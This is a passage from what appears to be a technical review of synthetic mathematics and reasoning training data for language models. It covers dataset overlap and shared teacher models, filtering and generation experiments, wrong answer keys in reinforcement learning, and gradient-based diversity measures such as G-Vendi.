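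They also found that a developer can estimate the pool size, K, from the average similarity of nearest neighbors. Predictions of the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, were off by 0.90 percent on average with this estimate and 0.77 percent with the true K. The method needs a reference sample with almost no repeats, which may be hard to get for generated problems.

All this evidence is indirect for reasoning problems. The texts were web documents, exact copies are the worst case, and the values of ρ in the example above are illustrations. A translation also keeps all of a text's content, while a repeated problem can have new numbers or a new setting. The formula doesn't count what a student learns from those changes.

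### Shared questions and shared teachers

Datasets can also repeat one another, because developers build on existing ones. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets and trace their sources, then the sources of those sources, producing a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 links. MATH was a direct source for 19 other datasets and GSM8K for 14. NuminaMath, a later collection partly derived from these two, was a source for 13 more.

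Some developers included the same data twice without noticing. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1 percent of the examples were exact copies from different sources. The highest share was 46 percent, in open-instruct-v1, which included the *Self-Instruct* data from more than one source. These figures underestimate the overlap because they count only exact copies.

Li and colleagues also compared whole datasets by Vendi score, a diversity measure that can be interpreted as the effective number of distinct items. Two pairs of identical items score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common with each other, and two items with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million examples, scored 133, while OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection about half that size, scored 438. The researchers then assembled 570,000 instructions taken only from datasets at the roots of the family tree,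 which scored 452.

OpenThoughts3 may contain more than 133 different problems despite its score of 133, because a Vendi score based on cosine similarity can't exceed the number of entries in each embedding, however large the dataset. OpenThoughts3 also covers only mathematics, programming and science, and Guha and colleagues included several answers to the same question. The comparison shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety, but it gives little evidence of how repetitive the mathematics problems are.

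The solutions in open datasets may be even more concentrated than the questions. The broadest count, Voronoi's chart *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (October 2026), covers 27 widely used datasets. In the 2025 datasets, it attributes 98 percent of the rows to Chinese models, mainly from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Voronoi describes DeepSeek-R1 as that year's default teacher. Nine of the 11 datasets from 2025 used Chinese models. One NVIDIA dataset dominates the row count, but the share is still 88 percent without it. The rows include instructions, answers and reasoning traces, and Voronoi advises treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

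Research papers support the general picture, though not the exact percentage. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that datasets made to reproduce that model's abilities typically pair mathematics or programming problems with checked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 itself. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) lists three datasets with a total of about 2.1 million examples with DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Guha and colleagues name QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, as another common teacher. Developers rely on these few models partly because they show their full reasoning, which developers can copy. Li and colleagues traced datasets rather than teachers, so their family tree can't confirm Voronoi's count.

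Two datasets can share both their questions and the model that answered them. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a collection in which 500,000 entries came whole from open datasets. For the other 900,000, the developers took questions from open datasets and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Training a model on this collection and several similar ones would give it far fewer new questions than the totals suggest, and most of the answers would be in one model's style.

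The teacher models may have changed since 2025. CHIMERA and NVIDIA's programming data, both from 2026, use different teachers, but each still relies heavily on a single model.

### From repetition to results

None of these measurements can show whether repetition harms a model trained on the data. Lingo and Chhajer tried to test this by training a small text classifier to sort generated items into categories. On packaging ideas, Dynamic Context Evolution raised the classifier's score from 15.2 to 30.5 percent. On exam questions, where it had removed the most repetition, the score fell from 33.2 to 1.2 percent.

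They attributed the drop to the size of the training set. They had left out categories with fewer than ten examples, and the more varied questions were spread over so many categories that only 197 training examples remained, compared with 688 from plain prompting. But when they loosened the similarity cut-off to 0.90 and kept five categories, the score rose to 44.9 percent with only 164 examples, so the number of categories probably mattered more than the number of examples.

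They also tested each classifier on items from its own dataset, so a repetitive dataset came with an easier test. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experiment would have to train the same student model on sets of equal size, with the same teacher and filters, and give every version the same outside test.

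## Experiments that change one pipeline step at a time

Two large studies from 2025 used supervised fine-tuning and changed one pipeline step at a time. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller and colleagues at Amazon compared ways of generating and filtering math problems. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments while designing the OpenThoughts3 dataset.

### Six filters on the same problems

Seegmiller and colleagues tested the filters on 150,000 problems based on GSM8K and MATH seed tasks, with three teacher solutions to each problem. They trained the same student model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, on the examples each filter kept. They then repeated the training with 45,000 examples from each filtered set, the size of the smallest set. The scores are averages of the results on the GSM8K and MATH tests.

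| Filter | Problems kept | Score, all kept | Score, 45,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Judged solvable, solution chosen by reward model | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| No filter, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| No filter, majority answer or else the first | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

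When the student trained on everything a filter kept, larger sets gave higher scores. When each set had 45,000 examples, all six scores were within 0.7 points of one another. Chance would produce about that much spread, since the limited number of test questions gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.6.

The fourth and last rows differ only in coverage, the share of problems kept. Both include the 90,000 problems on which at least two answers agreed, with solutions chosen the same way. The last row adds the 60,000 problems on which the teacher gave three different answers. At most one of three different answers can be right, so at least two thirds of the added solutions were probably wrong, unless the comparison missed equal answers written in different forms. Adding them still raised the score from 72.0 to 73.7.

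The last two rows both include all 150,000 problems and differ only in the correctness of the solutions. Where the first answer differed from two that agreed, the last row uses one of the agreeing solutions instead. This should have happened on about 15,000 problems, a third of the 45,000 on which exactly two answers agreed, or a tenth of the data. The average score rose from 73.0 to 73.7, entirely because of GSM8K, while the MATH score fell from 61.1 to 60.9.

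Wrong solutions may do little harm here because the student imitates every step, and many of the steps are right. A solution to the tank problem that computes 9 × 5 = 45 but then subtracts wrongly still shows the student most of the method.

The equal-sized comparison holds the number of examples fixed but not their difficulty. Strict agreement selects easier problems with more reliable answers, and these two effects could cancel out. In the other comparison, the student made five passes through every dataset, so a larger dataset also meant more training. Both tests also closely resemble the seed tasks, so it is unclear how the filters would affect performance on unfamiliar questions.

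### Ten generation strategies

Seegmiller and colleagues also compared ten published strategies using the same generator, teacher and student. They aimed for 150,000 problems per strategy and paired each problem with the teacher's first solution. The average in the table below covers five tests, including competition problems and altered versions of GSM8K questions. The last column gives the score on one of the five, a set of university textbook exercises. The student averaged 28.8 before training.

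| Strategy | What the generator does | Average | Textbook exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggester-Editor | Suggests extra steps, then adds them | 57.4 | 39.4 |
| Iterative Question Composing | Makes a problem one part of a larger one | 56.9 | 38.7 |
| Ask Me Anything | Turns a solved problem into a statement and asks about it | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Self-Verification | Turns a solved problem into a statement and hides a number | 54.8 | 38.1 |
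| Seeded Key Concepts | Uses a problem and a list of its concepts | 54.5 | 38.6 |
| Few-Shot | Imitates several examples | 53.9 | 37.2 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords a problem | 53.8 | 38.0 |
| Question Fine-Tuning | Writes problems without a seed, after training on the seed sets | 53.8 | 40.5 |
| Key Concepts | Uses only the list of concepts | 53.2 | 38.6 |
| FOBAR | Adds the answer to a problem and hides a number | 52.7 | 37.9 |

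The two strategies that make problems harder came first and also gave the best competition scores. Iterative Question Composing might turn Maya's problem into "Maya buys 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each with a 20-dollar note and spends her change on pens at 2 dollars each. How many pens does she get?" The student has to find the change, 8 dollars, before the answer, 4 pens.

Paraphrasing did as well as writing new problems from examples, even though it adds only new wording and solutions, not new mathematics. Much of the benefit of an ordinary synthetic problem may therefore come from the teacher's solution. Self-Verification and FOBAR are at a disadvantage in this table because they ran out of distinct problems before reaching 150,000.

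The researchers added two strategies of their own. One writes problems from a list of mathematical subjects, without seed tasks. The other inserts irrelevant information into existing problems. The subject-list strategy averaged only 52.6 but scored 40.9 on the textbook exercises. An even mix of it and Suggester-Editor scored 41.6 on that test, higher than either alone, and averaged 56.1.

Their final blend was 50 percent Suggester-Editor, 20 percent Iterative Question Composing, 20 percent subject-list problems and 10 percent problems with distractions. It averaged 57.5, about the same as Suggester-Editor alone and above the 56.2 weighted average of the ingredients' separate scores, so mixing made up for the weaker ingredients. The gain could come from variety, or from using fewer problems per strategy, since each additional problem from a single strategy tends to help less than the one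 before. The researchers chose the blend after seeing scores on these same tests, which favors it slightly.

The choice of teacher had a larger effect than mixing. With 50,000 Suggester-Editor problems, replacing the generator with another model lowered the MATH score from 56.4 to 54.9, while replacing the teacher lowered it to 49.3. GSM8K scores rose slightly in both cases. When the usual teacher wrote new solutions for OrcaMath, an existing set of 200,000 problems, the student's average on five tests rose from 46.1 to 53.8. As in the CHIMERA comparison, a gap between two datasets may come more from the solutions than from the problems.

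### Choosing questions and answers in OpenThoughts

Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 question-answer pairs in each experiment and averaged its scores on eight mathematics, programming and science tests. DeepSeek-R1 was the usual teacher. The team tested options for one pipeline step at a time and kept the best one when moving to the next step. This takes far fewer experiments than testing every combination, but it can miss an option that would have worked better with a different earlier choice.

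Small differences in these results mean little, because apparently random selections of questions from the same mathematics source gave averages of 38.1, 37.6 and 35.2 in three experiments. The published standard errors, mostly 0.3 to 0.5, cover variation between repeated tests of a trained model but not between training runs.

The researchers compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Training on questions written by models worked about as well as training on questions written by people. On the mathematics tests, the best model-written source led to a score of 58.8, and NuminaMath, which the researchers count as human-written, led to 58.5. On the science tests, questions that a model extracted from organic chemistry textbooks led to a score of 45.3, and physics questions from the StackExchange forums led to 43.2. Biology questions from the same forums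 led to only 34.8, so the two StackExchange sources differed far more than the best human-written and model-written sources did.

Choosing questions within a source had one of the largest effects. For mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question and kept those with the longest answers. This gave an overall average of 41.9, compared with 35.2 for random selection. For programming, they kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest, which gave an overall average of 43.0, compared with 39.7 for random selection. On the programming tests alone, however, the hardest questions gave 27.7 and random selection gave 28.6, so the whole gain came from mathematics and science.

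These rules can also fail. Difficulty ratings hardly improved the overall average for mathematics questions (35.5), and selecting by the length of GPT-4o-mini's answers gave 6.8, by far the worst result. This may be because badly formed questions can also produce long answers.

Questions with longer answers also give the student more text to learn from, even if the number of examples stays the same. In a separate experiment with 12,000 examples, removing those with more than 8,192 tokens of reasoning lowered the average score on four tests from 51.4 to 42.3, although this also left fewer examples. So part of the gain from choosing questions by answer length may come from more or longer reasoning rather than better questions.

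To test answer filters, the researchers generated 63,200 answers and kept 31,600 after filtering. They concluded that no filter was clearly better than using all the answers, but the full set was twice as large as the filtered one, so a random half of it is a fairer comparison.

| Answers used | Programming questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
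| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Answers that match the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |

When the training sets were the same size, filtering for correctness did slightly better than random selection on programming questions and slightly worse on the others. The differences are small enough to be noise, much as in the equal-sized comparison in *FLAMES*. Student models trained on 16,000 programming examples that had passed tests written by a model scored lower on all three programming benchmarks than those trained on 16,000 examples chosen at random.

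Correctness may matter more for larger students. With an earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.9 after training on verified answers and 45.0 after training on unverified ones. A 32-billion-parameter student did better with verified answers, averaging 64.5 compared with 62.1. This is only one comparison at each size, but it is a reason to test results from small students before applying them to large ones.

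### Whether variety matters

Adding sources generally lowered the scores. With 31,600 examples in total, the two best programming sources averaged 41.3 and the best sixteen averaged 36.4. Guha and colleagues conclude that source quality matters more than source diversity. But a set drawn from sixteen sources also contains more questions from weaker sources, so the table gives, in brackets, the average score of the same sources used separately.

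| Sources mixed | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2 | 41.3 (38.6) | 34.3 (37.8) | 33.7 (34.2) |
| Best 4 | 38.6 (38.0) | 34.7 (37.2) | 32.2 (33.1) |
| Best 8 | 37.0 (36.9) | 35.8 (36.3) | 31.1 (31.3) |
| Best 16 | 36.4 (35.3) | 33.8 (34.6) | 30.8 (28.8) |

Science had only 14 sources, so its last row presumably includes them all. For programming, the sources' average separate score was 3.3 points lower for the best sixteen than for the best two, which could account for most of the 4.9-point drop in the mixture's score. Seven of the twelve mixtures scored below the average of their sources used separately, and five scored above it. For mathematics, mixing the best eight sources worked better than mixing the best two. These results show that adding weaker sources lowers scores, but not consistently that variety itself helps or harms. A direct test would mix sources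 that score equally well on their own.

The researchers also varied the number of distinct questions by taking 1, 4 or 16 answers to each. With 16 answers per question, a set of 31,600 examples has at most 1,975 distinct questions. They tested each number of answers with each of three kinds of deduplication.

| Duplicates removed | Mathematics, 1 / 4 / 16 answers | Science, 1 / 4 / 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
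| None | 38.3 / 37.7 / 36.5 | 35.5 / 35.8 / 35.7 |
| Identical questions | 41.7 / 39.2 / 40.1 | 35.0 / 35.8 / 36.2 |
| Near-duplicates as well | 37.4 / 38.8 / 36.0 | 34.2 / 34.9 / 36.1 |

The results show no clear trend. Removing identical mathematics questions seems to help, but also removing near-duplicates cancels the gain, which is hard to explain if repetition was the problem. The paper's main text lists four answers per question as the best setting for mathematics, but in its detailed results, given above, one answer is best. The researchers chose 16 because it produces more examples from a limited supply of questions. With 16 answers each, the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3 cover only about 75,000 questions.

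The number of distinct questions can therefore fall a long way without much effect on the student's scores. But 1,975 randomly chosen questions may still include most of the common types in a source, so the experiment gives little evidence about a set of 1,975 variations on Maya's problem, or about a source that lacks whole kinds of reasoning.

The tests also limit the conclusion, because all eight that guided the choices cover mathematics, programming or science, the same subjects as the training data. The final model scored 53.3 percent on a newer test of the same kind, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, up from 8.0 percent before training. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more subjects, its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent. Those questions may be too hard for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the result does not support the idea that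 a narrow set of questions is enough for broad reasoning.

### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

Both studies trained students only by imitation. In RLVR, a wrong stored answer can lead to rewards for the student's mistakes, and experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how much damage this does.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenged earlier reports that a model could learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind one such report with GPT-5 Pro, an algebra program and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4 percent of "wrong" answers that were right or possibly right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 8.5 to 10 percent less accurate after training on the remaining 12,769 problems than after training on correct answers. When only a tenth of the answers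 were wrong, it was 1.5 percent less accurate.

The wrong answers came from the same model's earlier attempts, so the model could easily produce them again. During training, it earned more than twice as much reward from the wrong answers as from the correct ones. After training, it solved fewer test problems than before when given several attempts at each.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from mistakes made by people. They checked 600 questions from a dataset that teaches models to write database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percent more accurate after training on the corrected version. This is the strongest evidence that answer errors matter for large models too, though an error rate of 62 percent is unusually high.

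The harm from a wrong stored answer depends partly on whether the student ever gives that answer, a distinction Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*. If the stored answer to the question about the five posts is 7,193 instead of 40, the student never gives it and learns nothing from the problem. But if the stored answer is 50, training reinforces a tempting mistake.

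Even errors that the student never reproduces reduced the gain from training in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, replacing some stored answers with text the model was unlikely to write. The model's average score on six mathematics tests was 24.8 before training. It rose to 44.5 with 10 percent of the answers wrong, but only to 38.7 with 30 percent wrong and 36.1 with 50 percent wrong.

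Yang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by correcting answers during training. Their program replaces a stored answer with the student's most common answer if that answer has grown more frequent and was also the most common over earlier rounds. With half the stored answers wrong, this raised the score from 36.1 to 44.9. The supporting theory assumes that the student starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, which isn't true of a student that usually wrongly answers 50 to the posts question.

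In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much less harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. When they did this up to 20 percent of the time, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within a point of the result with error-free training. At 30 percent, it stayed within about two points. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 95 percent confidence interval at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

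These errors were less harmful partly because the program drew them afresh each time a problem came up. If it reverses the results with probability p, the student's expected update is roughly (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At p = 0.2, that update still points in the right direction, at about 60 percent of its usual size. The errors also partly cancel over repeated passes, which can't happen with a wrong stored answer because it is the same on every pass.

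Replacing the tests with a model's judgment introduced more systematic errors. In single runs, the student's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. Plesner and colleagues caution that these runs don't show which kinds of error caused the difference.

The student's earlier training also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen models still learned well in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers wrong, while a Llama model trained on mathematics got clearly worse at 50 percent.

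The Qwen and Llama models also differed in how many problems they needed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics gained 29.7 points on a MATH test from eight problems, about as much as it gained from 2,048 problems after the same number of training steps. The Llama models needed at least 512 problems for useful gains. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, because further pretraining on mathematics made a Llama model behave more like Qwen. RLVR scores may therefore be a poor measure of the problems' quality or variety when the model already has the relevant skills.

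Errors in synthetic answer keys are more like the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's experiment than the random errors in Plesner and colleagues'. A teacher's mistake stays in the dataset and is often one that the student also makes. In *FLAMES*, adding the 60,000 problems without a majority answer helped a student that learned by imitation. But if a developer used the teacher's first answers to those problems as keys for RLVR, probably at least 40,000 of those keys would be wrong, more than a quarter of the whole set.

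## Experiments that vary the diversity of the training data

In the experiments of Seegmiller and colleagues and of Guha and colleagues, the diversity of the problems changed only as a side effect of other choices. Other researchers have varied diversity on purpose and then tested the student model on problems unlike its training data. They first needed a way to measure diversity.

### The Vendi score

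Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use to estimate the effective number of species in a habitat. For a dataset of n items, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones.
2. Put the similarity of every pair in an n × n table and divide each entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the table, λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1, and each can be read as the share of the dataset that lies along one independent direction.
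4. Take the exponential of their entropy: exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If half the items are copies of one problem and half are copies of an unrelated one, two eigenvalues are 0.5, the rest are 0, and the score is 2. If the split is 90 to 10, the two eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is exp(0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303), or 1.38, so the rarer problem adds little to the score.

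Two items with a similarity of 0.8 have the same eigenvalues, so the score can be the same for a lopsided dataset and one whose items are all fairly similar. Other measures have the same weakness. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 of them on datasets that differed in one respect at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. No measure responded to just one of the three. The Vendi score was among the better ones, and the most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives. The results also depended on which model produced the embeddings.

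### Measuring diversity by its effect on a model

Choosing the similarity function is the hard part for reasoning problems. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases it on the gradient that each example produces in a model. Training on one example improves a model's performance on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters and a test problem has the gradient (0, 1). A training example with the gradient (1, 0) doesn't help with it, since the dot product is 0, but one with the gradient (0.8, 0.6) does. A developer who doesn't know what the test will be can therefore try to collect examples whose gradients point in many directions.

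G-Vendi is the Vendi score of these gradients. Each example's gradient comes from having a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, predict the solution from the problem, without updating the model's weights. G-Vendi therefore reflects variety in both the problems and the solutions. The gradients are all scaled to the same length, and a random projection compresses each one from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 while roughly preserving the dot products between them.

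### Three hundred training sets

Jung and colleagues drew their training sets from common pools so that the sets would be similar in quality. For mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote 1.5 million problems and solutions from prompts that each contained five examples based on GSM8K and MATH. They then selected sets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 problems.

Random sets of the same size would have had nearly the same diversity, so the researchers also selected problems in other ways. They made diverse sets by grouping the pool into clusters and sampling evenly across them, and narrow sets by starting with a few problems and repeatedly adding similar ones. They also mixed sets of different kinds. They judged similarity by both gradients and embeddings, so the sets varied in diversity on both measures. They made 300 sets in all, including some from a second pool, for a task in which a model decides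 whether one statement follows from another.

The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on each mathematics set and gave each model seven tests, including SAT questions and college mathematics. They divided the model's accuracy on each test by that of a model trained on the whole pool, then averaged the results. The table shows how well six measures predicted this average for sets of 100,000. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure ranked the sets in exactly the same order as the average did.

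| Measure | What it is based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | Gradients in a small model | 0.90 |
| Skill entropy | Mathematical skills that a language model identifies in each problem | 0.81 |
| Embedding Vendi | Embeddings | 0.75 |
| Embedding dissimilarity | Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 |
| Word-pair entropy | Pairs of neighboring words | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | How unexpected the text is to a small model | −0.63 |

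Every measure of variety predicted accuracy to some extent, and G-Vendi predicted it best. Perplexity correlated negatively with accuracy, so training sets with more unexpected text tended to produce worse student models. On the second task, G-Vendi's lead over embedding Vendi was smaller (0.89 to 0.84).

Some diverse sets of 10,000 problems gave better results on unfamiliar tests than less diverse sets of 100,000. On the familiar tests, MATH and GSM8K, size mattered more. Very low diversity still lowered scores on these tests. But for sets of 100,000, raising diversity above a G-Vendi score of about 40 did not reliably improve them.

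This is stronger evidence for the value of variety than the comparisons of pipelines, because the generator, the teacher and the number of examples were the same. But sets from one pipeline can still differ in difficulty and subject matter. A set grown from a few arithmetic problems may contain little else, and its student would do badly on college mathematics because it wasn't trained on the subject. Some of the unfamiliar tests were also not very unfamiliar. GSM-IC, for example, adds irrelevant details to school word problems like those in GSM8K. And since the researchers deliberately created very narrow and very diverse sets, the correlation would probably be weaker among the more similar datasets that a developer usually chooses between.

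A correlation found across 1-billion-parameter students may not hold for much larger models. Jung and colleagues repeated the test on five of the 10,000-problem sets with three student models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B. More diverse sets again gave better results, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter student varied by up to 25.4 percent. But five sets are few, and the leading models are far larger. A larger model may already have learned the methods that a narrow dataset leaves out. Repetition may also harm it more, as it did the larger models in Kazdan and colleagues' experiments with copied documents.

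### Many personas or many seed tasks

Jung and colleagues also tested whether variety in the setting of a problem can replace variety in the reasoning. They generated two datasets of 100,000 problems from prompts containing both personas and example problems. One dataset used many seed tasks and few personas, and the other did the reverse. They then trained students on samples from each dataset and again measured accuracy relative to a student trained on the full pool.

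| | Many seed tasks | Many personas |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas | 100 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy, 10,000 examples | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| Accuracy, 50,000 examples | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi, 10,000 examples | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Embedding Vendi, 10,000 examples | 22.0 | 24.5 |

The student trained on data from many seed tasks did much better, even though it had 10,000 examples and the other student had 50,000. G-Vendi ranked the two datasets in the same order as the students' performance. Embedding Vendi ranked them in the opposite order, because 10,000 personas bring in many different subjects and phrasings even when the problems have similar solutions.

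Ten thousand personas could not make up for having only a hundred seed tasks. The researchers changed both numbers at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that personas do harm.

Their published examples help explain why the two measures disagree. In one problem, Carol has $4.55 in quarters and nickels in her piggy bank, with seven more nickels than quarters, and the solver must find the number of nickels. The closest problem by embedding is also about coins in a piggy bank, but it requires only adding up their value. The closest by gradient is about a man who invests $165,000 in stocks and bonds, with 4.5 times as much in stocks as in bonds. Like Carol's problem, it requires an equation with an unknown. The gradient measure might well place the car park problem close to the chickens-and-rabbits problem, a match that the word-based filters missed.

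Gradients may also reflect the wording of solutions. In one of the published clusters, most solutions open with nearly the same phrase about following the given information step by step. Jung and colleagues chose clusters that were easy to interpret and acknowledge that many others were not. Kazdan and colleagues' results for weaker models also suggest that gradients reflect wording, and G-Vendi uses a model with only half a billion parameters. This sensitivity to wording may matter less here, because all the problems in the pool are in English and one model wrote all the solutions. It would matter more when comparing datasets from different teachers. Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets from different pipelines.

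### Filling the sparse clusters

The same gradients can guide the generation of new problems. The method, called Prismatic Synthesis, repeats four steps:

1. A program groups the examples in the pool into clusters with similar gradients. The number of clusters is 1 percent of the number of examples.
2. The generator receives five problems from the pool as examples and writes a new one.
3. The program finds the cluster to which the new example belongs and keeps the example only if that cluster is among the smaller half.
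4. The examples it keeps join the pool.

With 94,000 starting examples, there are 940 clusters, and the method keeps a new example only if it falls into one of the 470 smallest. Unlike an ordinary duplicate filter, which rejects a problem for being too similar to another one, this method can discard a new problem of a common type and keep a near-copy of a rare one, so it complements deduplication but doesn't replace it. Faulty problems may also end up in small clusters because few sound problems resemble them. As a safeguard, the teacher solved each problem three times, and the pipeline kept the problem only if at least two answers agreed.

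Jung and colleagues compared three ways of generating training problems: persona prompts, plain prompts that only showed examples, and Prismatic Synthesis. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on up to 100,000 problems from each method and averaged its scores on seven tests. Persona prompts did best below 5,000 problems, but their advantage then disappeared. Scores levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 problems with both kinds of prompt but kept rising with Prismatic Synthesis, which suggests that the prompts were producing more problems without adding many new kinds of reasoning.

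The researchers then used Prismatic Synthesis to generate PrismMath, a dataset of one million examples. The comparison with the other two methods stops at 100,000 examples, so the method's benefit at a million is harder to judge.

| Model | Teacher | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, before training on PrismMath | – | 54.1 |
| OpenR1-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 71.1 |
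| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 72.8 |
| PrismMath-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3 |

PrismMath-7B beat the other models despite having a smaller teacher, though that teacher had learned from solutions by the full DeepSeek-R1. The most informative comparison is with OpenR1-Qwen-7B (second row), because it trained on OpenR1-Math, the collection of 94,000 problems from which PrismMath grew. OpenR1-Qwen-7B gained 17 points and PrismMath-7B gained 21. The extra four points came with about ten times as many problems and a different teacher, so we can't credit them all to diversity.

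Selecting by gradient may also work less well for other tasks. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, trained models to write plausible sentences from a few given words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street". They found that choosing training sentences by gradient gave no better balance of quality and variety than using embeddings, which took less compute. However, this task calls for sentences that describe different scenes, and embeddings measure such differences well.

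### Earlier evidence on diversity

An earlier experiment had results more favorable to personas. In *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on natural text mixed with synthetic articles and exercises. To measure diversity, they had a language model sort ten texts at a time into clusters, then divided the number of clusters by the number of texts per cluster, so five clusters of two score 2.5 and two clusters of five score 0.4. They averaged the scores over 5,000 samples.

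In one comparison, GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 texts on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics from Wikipedia. The synthetic text had the same total weight in training each time. More topics generally gave higher diversity and better test results. More texts per topic helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed.

In another comparison, with 620,000 topics, adding a choice of styles and a persona as the intended reader improved both diversity and test results. These personas were added to an already wide range of topics, whereas Jung and colleagues used personas to make up for a shortage of seed tasks. The tests also covered general knowledge and everyday reasoning, where a change of setting may help the student model learn something useful. Diversity fell when GPT-4o was allowed to combine several topics in one text, which is a further reason to doubt the variety of NVIDIA's 14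 million concept problems.

Chen and colleagues controlled for quality less closely than Jung and colleagues did. For example, articles by GPT-4o were more diverse than articles by GPT-3.5 and trained better models, but GPT-4o also writes better. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped once the weight of the synthetic text passed 34 billion tokens, and suggested that redundancy was the cause. They had only 12.9 billion tokens of this text, so at the highest weight, 50 billion, each text counted almost four times. The drop may therefore reflect repeated use of the same texts, and is weak evidence about synthetic data in general.

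The survey by Havrilla and colleagues found that data quality mainly improves results on familiar tests, and it called diversity essential for unfamiliar ones. In one of the clearest diversity experiments it describes, models learned to rewrite strings of symbols according to rules. With the total number of examples fixed, models that saw a few examples of each of many rules did better on new rules than models that saw many examples of each of a few rules.

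The survey also covers studies in which more diverse data gave worse results. One reason is that selecting for diversity can bring in poor examples. Bukharin and Zhao, for instance, scored examples on a weighted sum of quality and diversity. When they put most of the weight on diversity, the trained model did worse overall than a model trained on examples chosen only for quality. It did better on the hardest instructions, though, which an average score would not show.

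### Variety in the solutions

Training data can also vary in the approaches its solutions use, which common measures detect poorly. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether two correct solutions to a problem from MATH used the same approach. Measures based on word pairs and embeddings often disagreed with the human judgments. Minor rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than solutions with different approaches. In a larger test with a language model as the judge, existing measures usually distinguished sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three.

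*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) introduces a diversity measure based on shape. If two solutions start from the same question, take different steps and reach the same answer, their steps form a loop when plotted as points. A program connects points that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. For each loop, it records the distance b at which the loop appears and the distance d at which the connections fill it in, and adds (d − b)²/4 to the score. A loop that appears at 0.3 and fills at 0.7 adds 0.04.

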